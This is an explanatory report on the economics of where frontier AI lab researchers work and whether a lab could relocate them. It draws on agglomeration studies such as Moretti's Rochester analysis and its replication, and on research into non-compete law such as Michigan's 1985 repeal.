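# Why frontier AI researchers cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and whether a lab could move them

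## Where frontier AI researchers work, and what moving them would mean

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Nobody publishes a full count of their research staff, meaning the scientists and engineers who design, train and test the models, but the evidence suggests that most of them work in or near two cities, San Francisco and London. (Chinese labs have centres of their own, chiefly Beijing and Hangzhou.)

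Economists call such a place a cluster, meaning that many employers and workers in one field are close together. They use "agglomeration" for both the tendency to gather this way and the gains that firms and workers get from it.

When a state proposes safety rules for AI developers, somebody usually objects that the developers will leave, as opponents of California's SB 1047 did in 2024. How seriously governments should take this objection depends a good deal on what "leave" means.

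### Four things a company can move

A company's legal registration is the easiest thing to move, because changing it is mainly work for lawyers and no researcher has to relocate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, lists it as a Delaware corporation. Most of its researchers work on the other side of the country. CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited* counts 182 companies that use the same London address as the registered office of Google DeepMind's British company.

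A headquarters can be little more than an address. Anthropic gives a private mailbox number on Market Street in San Francisco as the address of its "principal executive offices". OpenAI has its European headquarters in Dublin but chose London as its main research site outside San Francisco (Tech.eu, *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US*, 2026).

The computers that train and run AI models go where there is power and space. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter article by capefearadvisors, traces two of Anthropic's supply deals through its suppliers' filings: $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX for capacity in two clusters of data centres, and a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky. Researchers use these machines over a network and rarely need to see them, so a lab can expand its offices in a country without expanding its data centres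 there. In April 2026 OpenAI announced its first permanent London office one week after it paused its main British data centre project, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*.

In this report, relocation means moving the place where research staff work. A company can decide on its own to re-register elsewhere, but it can't decide for several hundred researchers who have homes, visas, partners with jobs and, in the Bay Area and London, other employers who would like to hire them.

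Whether a lab could move its researchers is a separate question from whether it would gain by doing so. A move could work if enough of them would go and would work about as well afterwards. The gain depends partly on whom a safety rule covers. The rule might apply to anyone who develops models inside a jurisdiction, or to anyone who offers a model to customers there. A lab can't avoid the second kind of rule by moving its researchers unless it also gives up those customers.

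### The labs and their sites

OpenAI's main base is San Francisco, where new leases took it past 1 million square feet of office space, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). Its London team is much smaller but does central work. According to Tech.eu, the team has contributed to OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, and to the GPT-5.2 model.

Anthropic also has its main base in San Francisco, with more offices elsewhere. In April 2026, its *Join our team* page listed a research engineering job on the Discovery team in San Francisco only, and a job programming Google's TPU chips in San Francisco, New York or Seattle. In January, the company was looking for 250,000 to 450,000 square feet in Manhattan, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Seeks New Manhattan Office Space in NYC Expansion* (2026). It also has offices in London and Dublin, and one in Zurich that it describes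 as research-focused.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, began in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, but its headquarters are still in London, as Fortune (2025) noted. It also has a large presence in California because Google merged it in 2023 with Google Brain, the company's other main AI research group. Its neighbours in London's Knowledge Quarter include Meta and two British AI firms, Synthesia and Wayve, according to CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026). Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models, but public figures for their research sites are too sparse to map.

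The headcounts come from several sources. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes Anthropic's total from the company's share-sale filing, and Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026) takes the London figures from a post by an Anthropic executive. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* gives the number of OpenAI researchers in London and DeepMind's British total. DeepMind's worldwide total has the weakest sourcing, because Longterm Wiki's *Google DeepMind* entry takes it from Wikipedia.

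| Lab | All staff, worldwide | All staff, London | Researchers, London |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | about 4,500, March 2026 (Fortune) | about 200, April 2026 (RTÉ) | about 30, February 2026 (City AM) |
| Anthropic | about 5,300, September 2026 (EconoTimes) | over 200, April 2026 (Mobile World Live) | around 60, safety research only (Mobile World Live) |
| Google DeepMind | about 6,000, 2025 (Longterm Wiki) | about 2,000 in the whole UK, February 2026 (City AM) | no public figure |

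Based on these numbers, DeepMind still employs most of London's frontier AI staff. It has about ten times as many British staff as either rival, though an unknown share of the 2,000 don't do research.

The table has no column for the Bay Area because none of the three labs publishes that number. Job advertisements are a rough substitute. In July 2026 the jobs-data site TrueUp listed 728 openings at OpenAI, 72% of them in the Bay Area and 11% each in New York and Seattle. The shares overlap because one advertisement can name several cities. New York and Seattle are therefore secondary sites for the company as a whole, but it is harder to tell whether they are research sites.

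### How many are researchers

Most people at a frontier lab don't do research. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, ran a lab of 500 people in December 2025, according to the description of his interview in Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). That is roughly one in nine of the approximately 4,500 people OpenAI employed a few months later. The London team of 30 would be about 6% of Chen's lab.

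Research was also a small share of the jobs advertised in early March 2026, making up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI (Denain and Hutcheson, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, 2026). Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, with 31% and 28%. Denain and Hutcheson warn that advertisements show the jobs a company wants to fill, not its current staff, and that a single listing may lead to ten hires or none.

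It is also unclear who counts as a frontier AI researcher. TrueUp lists 39% of OpenAI's openings under software engineering and 10% under AI, but some of those software engineers build the systems that training runs on. If the 500-person lab is the whole research staff, OpenAI would need to persuade 500 people to move. If everyone in both TrueUp categories counts, and the company's staff has the same mix as its openings, it would need to persuade more than 2,000, though in neither case would it need to move its salespeople.

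### How poor the numbers are

Even total headcount is uncertain. Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information, *OpenAI* (2026), put OpenAI's mid-2026 headcount at roughly 4,500, while TrueUp put it at 7,000. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026) estimated 10,021 from public professional data. Outdated counts may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, cautions that a reported staff count may already be months old. OpenAI was also growing fast and planned to reach about 8,000 people by the end of the year.

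The data also has problems that its age doesn't explain. Revelio Labs classes OpenAI as a financial services company and has no category for research. Its companion page, *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026), lists 1,341 people at Anthropic at the end of 2024, while Anthropic's own filing gives about 940. The page also places more Anthropic staff in Sub-Saharan Africa (133) than in Western Europe (109), which is hard to believe.

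City-level estimates are worse. In July 2025, *Company Insights*, a page from the sales-software vendor Unify, listed 1,198 OpenAI employees in San Francisco and 84 in London. By April 2026, it listed 1,767 and 92. The total across all locations was 2,659 both times, and the whole increase in the named cities came out of a leftover category called "Other", so the figures don't show that OpenAI's headcount grew.

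Counts of researchers, by contrast, are too low. A tracker run by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) showed 171 "AI workers" at OpenAI in November 2025, about a third of the size of the lab Chen was running a month later. DeepMind's statutory accounts give no number of employees because, as FutureSearch explains, other Alphabet companies formally employ its staff. The accounts instead record a recharge for staff costs, which was £1.01 billion in 2024. Google's British arm does report its total staff, 7,029 for 2024 according to City AM, but gives no separate figure for research.

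*Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026), by the property firm CBRE, reports that 26% of the Bay Area's tech workers have AI skills, compared with 20% in Seattle and 17% in each of Boston, New York and Austin. These are shares of each area's own tech workers, not of America's AI specialists or of the people who build frontier models. They measure the depth of the local pool from which a lab might recruit. The data come from LinkedIn in June 2026 and cover only the United States and Canada, so London is absent. CBRE's count includes 751,000 people, while the three labs in the table employ fewer than 16,000 in total across all roles and countries, so at most about 2% of the people counted could work at one of them.

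The Bay Area's share of AI jobs is larger under narrower definitions. *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), by the Washington think tank Brookings, puts it at 13% of all AI-related job postings in the country. For generative AI, the branch that produces text and images, the share was nearly a quarter of postings in the year to July 2023, according to Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster in the big hubs*. For OpenAI alone, it is the 72% above. The comparison is loose because the years and methods differ and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. But it fits Brookings' view at the time that cheap computing might let people adapt existing models almost anywhere, while the cost, talent and computing needed to build the underlying models tend to keep that work in a few hubs.

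### Marshall's three sources of agglomeration

The classic explanation for clusters comes from Alfred Marshall, an English economist who asked in *Principles of Economics* (1890) why certain trades stayed in certain towns for generations. Economists still group the causes much as he did, into shared suppliers, labour pooling and knowledge spillovers.

Shared suppliers are specialists that a whole local industry can keep busy but a single firm could not. For AI labs, these include lawyers and investors. The outside law firms on the cover of Anthropic's filing are in Palo Alto and Redwood City, just south of San Francisco, and the Bay Area has attracted 80% of US venture capital for AI since 2020, according to CBRE. These suppliers seem to do little to keep researchers in the area. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.2 billion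 on personnel, according to EconoTimes, and much of that computing is far from San Francisco.

Labour pooling is the advantage of a local job market with many workers and many employers. A lab that needs a rare skill can find it nearby, and a researcher whose project ends can find another job without moving. Nearly half of the people OpenAI hired over three years came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft, about a quarter from Google alone, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*. The first three have their headquarters in Silicon Valley. The figures cover hires of all kinds and don't show where each person lived. Pooling makes it harder for a lab to leave, because its researchers would have to give up having other employers close by, and those employers could offer a job to anyone who would rather stay.

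A knowledge spillover occurs when useful know-how passes from one firm's people to another's without payment. It can happen over dinner, but it is easiest to see when people change jobs. Seven former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021, according to the investment site inter.capital, and Palazzolo notes that many of OpenAI's technical staff came from Google, DeepMind, Nvidia and Meta. At OpenAI, Chen helps rank about 300 internal research projects, according to the Core Memory Podcast. A researcher who left OpenAI would know which ideas had failed, so the next employer could skip them, and OpenAI would receive nothing in return.

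When a researcher changes jobs, the new employer fills a post, which is labour pooling, and the new colleagues learn from the newcomer, which is a spillover. The two are therefore hard to tell apart in practice, but they affect a lab's decision about moving differently. Every lab gains from a deep pool of recruits, while a lab that believes it is ahead may lose more from spillovers than it gains, and might even welcome some distance from other labs. Much depends on whether researchers do better work with many others nearby, which headcounts can't show. One measurement of this comes from Rochester, New York, where Kodak's decline shrank the cluster around inventors who worked for other firms.

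## Kodak's decline in Rochester: do researchers do better work in a larger cluster?

In 1996 Kodak was the leading maker of camera film and employed 51% of the inventors in Rochester, New York. Then digital photography destroyed the market for film, and the number of Kodak inventors in the city fell from a peak of 1,254 to 204 in 2007. Other inventors in Rochester worked at companies such as Bausch & Lomb and General Motors, whose products had little to do with film. Their markets had not collapsed, but they now worked in a much smaller cluster.

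The economist Enrico Moretti (2019), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, used Rochester's inventors outside Kodak to test whether inventors do better work when many others are nearby. Comparing places can't settle this, because inventors in Silicon Valley may patent more than inventors in small towns either because Silicon Valley helps them or because it attracts people who would have patented a lot anywhere. Rochester's cluster shrank because Kodak declined, which had nothing to do with the talent of the inventors outside Kodak. The *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, published the study in 2021.

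### The Rochester comparison

Moretti measured productivity by the number of patents an inventor applied for in a year, and split each patent equally among its inventors. He left out everyone at Kodak, in any city, and everyone with photography patents, because the fall in demand for film could have hurt their work directly. He then measured how much output changed for each of the 8,213 remaining inventors who patented in both 1996 and 2007. He counted anyone who lived in Rochester in 1996 as a Rochester inventor, even if they later moved away, so that people who chose to leave wouldn't distort the comparison.

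The results are in natural logarithms, which need some care. The Rochester cluster shrank by 0.492 relative to clusters in other cities. Moretti calls this a 49.2% decline, but a drop of 0.492 in logs is a drop of about 39%, since e^−0.492 is about 0.61. The log productivity of the non-Kodak inventors fell by 0.206 relative to inventors elsewhere, which is about 19%. (Inventors in other cities also patented less in 2007 than in 1996. Their log productivity fell by 0.206, by coincidence the same number, and Rochester's fell by 0.412.)

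The size of the drop depends a lot on which inventors one compares. When Moretti compared everyone who patented in 1996 with everyone who patented in 2007, instead of following the same people, Rochester's relative decline was only about 6% to 9%. He suggests that other Rochester employers hired some of the best people Kodak laid off, which would have raised the average. Following the same people also limits the sample to inventors still patenting after eleven years, who are unusual, and Moretti's estimates tend to be larger for people with long patenting careers.

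Moretti tried to rule out other explanations. Xerox was also in Rochester and also struggled that decade, but dropping its inventors from the data made little difference. Kodak's suppliers might have suffered because they lost orders, rather than because the local cluster shrank. Moretti asked Kodak for a list of suppliers and didn't get one, so he used industry data to identify likely ones, and the decline remained when he removed those too.

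Still, the result comes from one city, so the 19% includes the effect of anything else that went wrong in Rochester, but not in other cities, between 1996 and 2007. Even if the shrinking cluster caused all of it, the comparison can't separate knowledge spillovers from labour pooling, because inventors with fewer employers to choose from may also end up in jobs that suit them less well. Moretti calls the result "by no means direct proof of productivity spillovers".

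### From one city to the whole country

The second part of the study covers 179 American cities from 1971 to 2007. It follows 109,846 "star" inventors, roughly the top tenth by number of patents. In simplified form, Moretti estimated this equation:

ln(patents) = α × ln(cluster size) + fixed effects + error

"Patents" is the number of patents one inventor has in one year. "Cluster size" is the number of other inventors in the same city, field and year, as a share of all inventors in that field. α is an elasticity, the percentage change in patents that goes with a 1% change in cluster size.

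A fixed effect is a separate constant for each member of a group, and it removes whatever the members' observations have in common. With one for each inventor, the regression compares people with themselves in other years and not with more or less talented people. Moretti also included fixed effects for:

- each firm;
- each city in each year, which takes care of rents, schools or a new airport;
- each field in each city, which takes care of, say, Stanford's lasting strength in computer science;
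- each field in each year, which takes care of national changes in how readily firms patent software.

He added similar terms for 579 narrower technology classes. With all these terms included, he estimates α from inventors who change city or field, and from fields that grow or shrink relative to others in the same city.

The estimate of α is 0.0662, with a standard error of 0.0138. If a cluster becomes k times as large, patents per inventor should change by a factor of k^0.0662. Doubling the cluster should therefore raise patents per inventor by about 4.7% (2^0.0662 ≈ 1.047), and moving to a cluster one tenth the size should lower them by about 14% (0.1^0.0662 ≈ 0.859). The 95% confidence interval for that loss is about 9% to 19%.

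In 2007 the Bay Area had 26.1% of America's computer science inventors. The table uses the same formula to show roughly what the elasticity implies for one of them who moved to another city.

| Destination | Share of US computer science inventors, 2007 | Implied change in patents per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York | 9.1% | −7% |
| Seattle | 8.3% | −7% |
| Austin | 5.9% | −9% |
| Boston | 4.7% | −11% |
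| Gainesville, Florida (the median cluster) | about 0.03% | −36% |

These losses are small for any city that a lab would seriously consider. If research output grew in proportion to headcount, a lab of 500 researchers could make up a 7% loss by hiring about 40 more. The table also assumes that the inventor moves alone. A lab that moved everyone would take part of its cluster with it, because Moretti's measure counts colleagues as well as people at other firms.

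His estimate for computer science alone is higher, at 0.194, which would mean a 36% loss from moving to a cluster one tenth the size. But that version of the model leaves out the city-by-year effects, and the estimate for all fields together also rises without them, to 0.108.

Whoever left would bear most of the loss. Moretti estimates that Cisco's presence raised the output of other Bay Area computer scientists by only 0.2%, so its neighbours would have lost little if it had left. The figure for Microsoft in Seattle, where it dominated the field, is 8%.

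At the national elasticity of 0.0662, the shrinking of Rochester's cluster should have cut output by about 3%, but output fell by 19% among the inventors Moretti followed. Even his smaller Rochester estimates imply an elasticity between 0.134 and 0.249, which is two to four times the national figure. Perhaps a sudden collapse does more damage than a gradual change, or Rochester had other problems that the controls missed.

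### Wiebe's corrections

Fixed effects leave two problems unsolved. Employers in large clusters may be good at spotting inventors who are about to become more productive, in which case those inventors would have improved without moving. Or something local, such as a subsidy for biotech firms, may both attract inventors and help them patent.

To check for rising stars, Moretti used an event study, which tracks inventors' output for five years before and after they move. He found no rise before the move, then an immediate increase that mostly lasted. To check for local causes, he used an instrumental variable, which changes the size of a cluster but doesn't affect an inventor's output in any other way. His instrument was the growth, in other cities, of firms with a local office. Microsoft, for example, had three computer science inventors in Boston in 1996 and was hiring elsewhere. That hiring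 made its Boston office more likely to grow too, but it shouldn't otherwise have affected an inventor at another Boston firm. This method also gave positive estimates of the effect of cluster size on output.

Both checks contained errors. Michael Wiebe (2026), in a comment with the same title as the paper, showed that the event study didn't use the changes in cluster size that came from moving, although moving was the event. When he let an inventor's output in each year depend on how much larger or smaller the new cluster was, he found no effect. The instrument required the year-to-year change in a firm's number of inventors, but Moretti's code hadn't sorted the data by city, so it calculated differences between cities instead. When Wiebe corrected this, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

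The null result in the event study doesn't prove that cluster size has no effect. Wiebe points out that the data may count some people as movers when they never moved. Their output wouldn't show any effect of moving, so including them would pull the estimate towards zero. Wiebe's appendix suggests two ways this could happen. The patent database splits the records for Fremont, California, between three economic areas (23%, 34% and 43%), so an inventor who never left Fremont could appear to change cities. The code also removed suffixes from names, which merged Paul H. Hamisch, Jr. and Paul H. Hamisch, Sr. into one person.

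The appendix documents eight further problems, some of which matter when applying the elasticity to an AI lab. The code that builds the dataset gives slightly different results each time it runs, which explains why the published article contains three values for the main elasticity (0.0676, 0.0669 and 0.0662). Wiebe gets 0.0588 on a reproducible dataset. With that value, the loss from a move to a cluster one tenth the size falls only from 14% to 13%.

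He also found that the elasticity varies much more with cluster size than the original analysis showed, from 0.019 in the smallest quarter of clusters to 0.143 in the largest quarter. The Bay Area is the largest cluster in computer science. At an elasticity of 0.143, a move to a cluster one tenth its size would be associated with 28% fewer patents. But for the 90% of inventors who aren't stars, the overall elasticity is slightly negative.

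Moretti also reported that patents from larger clusters received more citations each, which would suggest higher quality. Wiebe traced this mostly to how the code treated patents with no citations. After his corrections, doubling a cluster's size is associated with about 4% to 5% fewer citations per patent. Firms in large clusters may file more weak patents for use in lawsuits. Accounting for citations weakens the association between cluster size and patenting but doesn't eliminate it. In a different kind of model, Wiebe got an elasticity of 0.12 for the number of patents and 0.08 when he weighted each patent by its citations.

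The correlation between cluster size and patenting remains, but the national data now provide little evidence that it is causal. The Rochester comparison used neither the event study nor this instrument, and none of Wiebe's ten issues concerns it directly. But it draws on the same patent database, so the problems with names and cities could affect it too. The causal argument therefore rests largely on one city, Rochester, where the losses were several times larger than the national elasticity would predict.

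The *American Economic Review* printed the comment in July 2026, and the issue's table of contents lists no reply from Moretti. In a blog post, *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe writes that Moretti never answered a July 2023 email about the event study, but later refereed the comment for the journal and gave useful feedback. Wiebe had started the work for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that relied on Moretti's study in its housing policy grants. He advises readers who wonder whether to believe in agglomeration effects on innovation, "don't update too much on this paper".

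### Other ways to look for spillovers

Other economists have looked for spillovers with methods that don't depend on Moretti's code. Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, use state income taxes. Top inventors tend to move to states that tax high earners less, so a tax rise in New Jersey might send some of them to California for reasons unrelated to how productive Californian inventors were about to become. They use taxes in other states to predict how many top inventors arrived in each of 716 commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labour market) between 1977 and 2009. They then check whether the inventors already living there patented more.

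One additional top inventor raised local patenting by 6%. Some of that gain went to the newcomer's colleagues and co-inventors, who would learn from the newcomer through their work anyway. Among other local inventors, the gain was 4%. This 4% gain is closer to a strict knowledge spillover than anything in the Rochester comparison, which used a different patent database.

The 4% and 6% can't hold everywhere, though. The zone around Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, received 724 top inventors over the 33 years, or about 22 a year. At 6% each, every year's arrivals would have raised local patenting to more than twice what it would have been without them, which is hard to believe. The average zone received one top inventor every two and a half years, so the estimate probably applies better to small places, where a single newcomer can make a large difference.

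Patent citations are more direct evidence, because a patent lists earlier patents that it builds on. In 1993 Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson tested whether patents tend to cite others from the same metropolitan area. Some would do so even without spillovers, because firms in the same industry already cluster. So for each citing patent they chose a control patent of similar date and technology that didn't cite the earlier patent. The citing patents came from the same area as the earlier patent more often than the controls did.

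Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean objected in 2005 that the technology classes behind these controls were too broad. A patent on one kind of chip might be matched with a control from a different part of the electronics industry that clusters elsewhere. When they used narrower classes, the local effect within the United States largely disappeared, although inventors still cited patents from their own country unusually often. The original authors disputed that narrower controls were better. Murata and Nakajima think spillovers are local, and cite work from 2014 that measured distances directly.

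David Atkin, Keith Chen and Anton Popov looked more directly at how spillovers might happen. They used smartphone location data to find when workers from different Silicon Valley firms were in the same place, then checked whether those firms went on to cite each other's patents. Because people arrange to meet those they want to learn from, the researchers had to isolate meetings that nobody had planned for that purpose. They did this by looking at how often workers from neighbouring firms in unrelated industries met. They found that face-to-face meetings led to more citations. If that's right, a video call from another city is an imperfect substitute, because people don't meet strangers by chance on video calls.

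The evidence from universities is less favourable to clusters. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, so some departments lost many people and others lost none. In a 2012 study, Fabian Waldinger compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained, and found that losing more colleagues, or better ones, did not reduce how much they published. Moretti cites this study as an exception to the general finding that spillovers are positive. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2010 that when a star life scientist died suddenly, the star's co-authors published 5% to 8% less, adjusted for quality. The decline depended much more on how close their research topics were than on whether they had worked in the same place.

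One possible reason for the difference is that academics publish. A German physicist could still read a dismissed colleague's papers, wherever the colleague had gone, but an engineer can't read work that a rival company keeps secret. If so, location should matter more in fields where people keep more secrets.

### What AI labs don't publish

AI used to be a very open field. In *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos mapped research on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, using papers that anyone could download. They found that Google, Microsoft and Baidu were among the most active institutions, and they note that people in the field saw open publication as a way to attract talent. Even so, the strongest clusters tended to form in regions that had both research and related industry, and the geography of the field was already becoming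 more stable after some early volatility. The field clustered while the companies were still publishing, so secrecy can't be the main reason it did.

Frontier labs have since become more guarded. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's architecture, training data and training method. Labs also know much that would never have gone into a paper anyway, such as which data mixtures work, how to rescue a large, unstable training run, and which promising ideas failed.

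Nobody seems to have good measurements of how fast such know-how passes between labs, or whether it passes faster within a city. Individual cases are suggestive at best. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, without explaining the training in detail. Four months later, DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, published a method for building a comparable model. A lab outside San Francisco can learn from a product that a certain approach works, and that may be the most valuable thing to know. But an outsider can't tell how much of the method DeepSeek worked out alone, or whether a lab near OpenAI would have done it sooner.

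Patents won't fill this gap. Firms differ greatly in how much they patent. Moretti cites a survey in which drug and chemical companies applied for patents on more than two-thirds of their innovations, and food and steel companies on fewer than 15%. Failed experiments can't be patented, and training methods are poor candidates because a patent would reveal the method to rivals, and the owner would struggle to find out whether they were using it.

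Moretti's data also stop in 2007 and Murata and Nakajima's in 2009, before deep learning took off, and neither study covers inventors in London. Applying the 14% figure to a frontier lab assumes that a correlation among American patent holders of that period is causal and also holds for AI researchers now. The true loss could be smaller, since the corrected tests found no effect, or larger, if researchers mainly learn things from people at nearby labs that the labs never patent. Job changes are probably the most important way this know-how spreads, and how easily researchers can change employers depends partly on the law of the state where they work.

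## Michigan's 1985 law change: what non-competes do to researchers' moves

In California, a researcher can leave one lab and immediately join its closest rival. In most other US states, the first lab could prevent this with a non-compete, a contract term that bars a worker from joining or founding a rival for a set time after leaving, usually one or two years. By 2014, 35% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs had signed a non-compete, according to a survey cited in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023).

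According to one well-known theory, this difference in law is why Silicon Valley overtook its rivals. California is a poor place to test the theory because its rule dates from 1872, which leaves no earlier period to compare. Michigan is more useful because it began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, and researchers could compare what its inventors did before and after the change.

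### California's rule and how far it reaches

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership that is breaking up. A founder who sells a start-up to Google can therefore make a binding promise not to compete with it, which an ordinary employee cannot do. Before 1872 California followed the common law and enforced reasonable non-competes, as many states still do, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 699 (Caballero)* (2023). An amendment that took effect in 2024 requires courts to void a non-compete in an employment contract "no matter how narrowly tailored" (the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*).

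Many employers in California used non-competes anyway, perhaps because workers who don't know that a clause is void may obey it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023), a second 2024 change, therefore lets workers sue an employer that includes a void clause in a contract or tries to enforce one. It also applies to contracts signed outside California for jobs outside California. Taken literally, it would let an engineer in Boston escape a Massachusetts non-compete by taking a job in San Francisco.

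Courts have mostly not taken it that literally. The leading case is the First Circuit's *DraftKings Inc. v. Hermalyn* (2024). Michael Hermalyn lived in New Jersey and worked for DraftKings, a betting company based in Massachusetts. He had signed a one-year non-compete under Massachusetts law, then left for a rival's office in Los Angeles. To escape the non-compete, he had to show that California had a "materially greater interest" in the dispute than Massachusetts. The court found that he hadn't, partly because he had never worked for DraftKings in California. It upheld an order that barred him from competing anywhere in the United States for a year.

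Even a federal court in California refused to apply the new law to a man who lived in Nevada and had signed a contract under Maryland law. Smith, Mufson and DiGennaro (2025), in *California's Noncompete Ban Getting Sidestepped in Court Rulings*, saw a trend in such cases. (Their law firm represented DraftKings.)

Workers have had more success in court since then. In August 2025 a federal appeals court revived Lisa Carrandi's claim under the California law. She had signed her non-compete in Georgia but later moved to California and worked there for the same employer. The court did not decide which state's law governs the claim (Foley & Lardner, *Did the Eleventh Circuit Just Open the Door to Potential Extraterritorial Application*). In June 2026 a North Carolina court held a local biotech company liable under the California law for trying to enforce void terms against a co-founder. Seyfarth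 (2026), a law firm, treats the case as a warning to employers nationwide, but the contract was unusual because it specified California law, and the terms barred him from recruiting the company's staff and customers, not from working for a rival.

So California's ban protects people who work in the state quite well, but it protects people who move there later much less reliably. There is no national rule either. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes in 2024, but a court in Texas set its rule aside before it took effect.

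The DraftKings opinion also recounts that in 2009 a Massachusetts legislator proposed a ban modelled on California's, and business leaders threatened to leave the state if it passed. It didn't pass, so the threat went untested. In 2018, after years of argument, Massachusetts adopted a compromise that bans non-competes for lower-level workers and usually limits them to a year for everyone else.

### Gilson's legal explanation and Saxenian's cultural one

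The Massachusetts legislator was thinking of the computing companies along Route 128, a highway around Boston. They were serious competitors to Silicon Valley in the 1970s, but by the early 1990s the Valley was well ahead.

AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, attributed this mainly to culture in 1994. Engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs often, discussed their work with people at rival firms and felt more loyal to their field than to their employer. The big companies along Boston's Route 128 were more secretive and self-sufficient, and they expected people to stay. When the market changed, Silicon Valley firms could learn from one another and recombine, while Boston companies had to rely largely on their own knowledge.

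Ronald Gilson, a law professor, accepted much of this description in 1999 but thought the culture had a legal cause. California, unlike Massachusetts, didn't enforce non-competes. In a fast-moving industry, an engineer's knowledge loses much of its value during a year or two away, so a non-compete keeps it from reaching a rival while it is still useful. Each company would like to keep its own people and hire everyone else's, but if they all hold on to their people, they all learn less. California's rule prevented this, and Gilson argued that job-hopping became a habit because the law allowed it. He called the rule a historical accident because nobody adopted it to help a technology industry.

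If Saxenian is right, researchers who moved with a lab could take some of their habits with them, at least if enough of them went. On Gilson's account, the habits depend on the law and would weaken in a state that enforces non-competes.

One difficulty for Gilson is that North Dakota and Oklahoma have long banned non-competes too, and neither has a Silicon Valley, so a ban clearly isn't enough. A 2006 study by Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found that computer workers changed employers more often in California's technology clusters than in those of other states. But they warned that they couldn't separate the law's effect from other local influences such as culture. Ideally, one would test that effect by changing the law in one state and leaving everything else alone.

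### Michigan's accident

Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905, when Detroit's car industry was young and full of new firms. On 27 March 1985 the state passed an antitrust reform that repealed several older laws, including the one that contained the ban.

Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, looked for signs that anyone had intended to repeal the ban on non-competes. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis never give non-competes as a reason for the bill. One Michigan labour lawyer told them that the change came "really out of the blue", and another said lawyers noticed the repeal only afterwards. Two years after the repeal, the legislature required non-competes to be reasonable but didn't restore the ban.

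Because the repeal was accidental, it is easier to attribute later changes in job moves to the law. If Michigan's employers had lobbied for it because they were losing engineers, those changes might instead reflect whatever had been driving the engineers away. The repeal also took effect abruptly, making enforceable the non-competes that many firms probably already had in their contracts, as Californian firms did.

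Marx and his co-authors tracked careers through patents. A patent names its inventors and usually their employer, so when someone's next patent belongs to a different company, that person has probably changed jobs. The researchers then used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Michigan after 1985 − Michigan before) − (comparison states after 1985 − comparison states before)

The comparison states, which included California, Minnesota and Washington, restricted non-competes throughout the period. Subtracting their change in job moves from Michigan's removes national trends, such as a boom in which everyone changes jobs more often. Because this doesn't remove the effects of problems specific to Michigan, such as the car industry's many troubles, the researchers controlled for those separately.

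After the repeal, inventors in Michigan changed employers less often relative to inventors in the comparison states. The drop was sharpest among inventors with firm-specific skills and those who specialised in a narrow technical field. A non-compete typically lists competitors the worker may not join, but doesn't stop the worker from practising a trade. The paper contrasts a C++ programmer, who can find work in an unrelated industry, with a speech recognition scientist, whose likely employers nearly all compete with the last one. Someone who specialises in training very large models is in much the same position as the speech scientist.

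Some people seem to have changed fields to avoid non-competes. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016), a second study of the repeal, found that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industry, relative to similar workers elsewhere, and that those who switched earned less. Their experience was probably worth less in their new jobs.

### The inventors who left Michigan

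Another way to avoid a non-compete is to leave the state. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) tested whether people did this in *Regional disadvantage?*, using career histories for 540,780 inventors across the US. They looked at moves to states that didn't enforce non-competes, and compared Michigan with states that had kept their bans on them.

After 1985, the risk that an inventor would emigrate was 1.35 times its earlier level in Michigan and 0.68 times its earlier level in the comparison states. The risk in Michigan therefore roughly doubled relative to the comparison states (1.35 / 0.68 ≈ 1.99). If few inventors emigrated before the change, even a doubling could involve few people.

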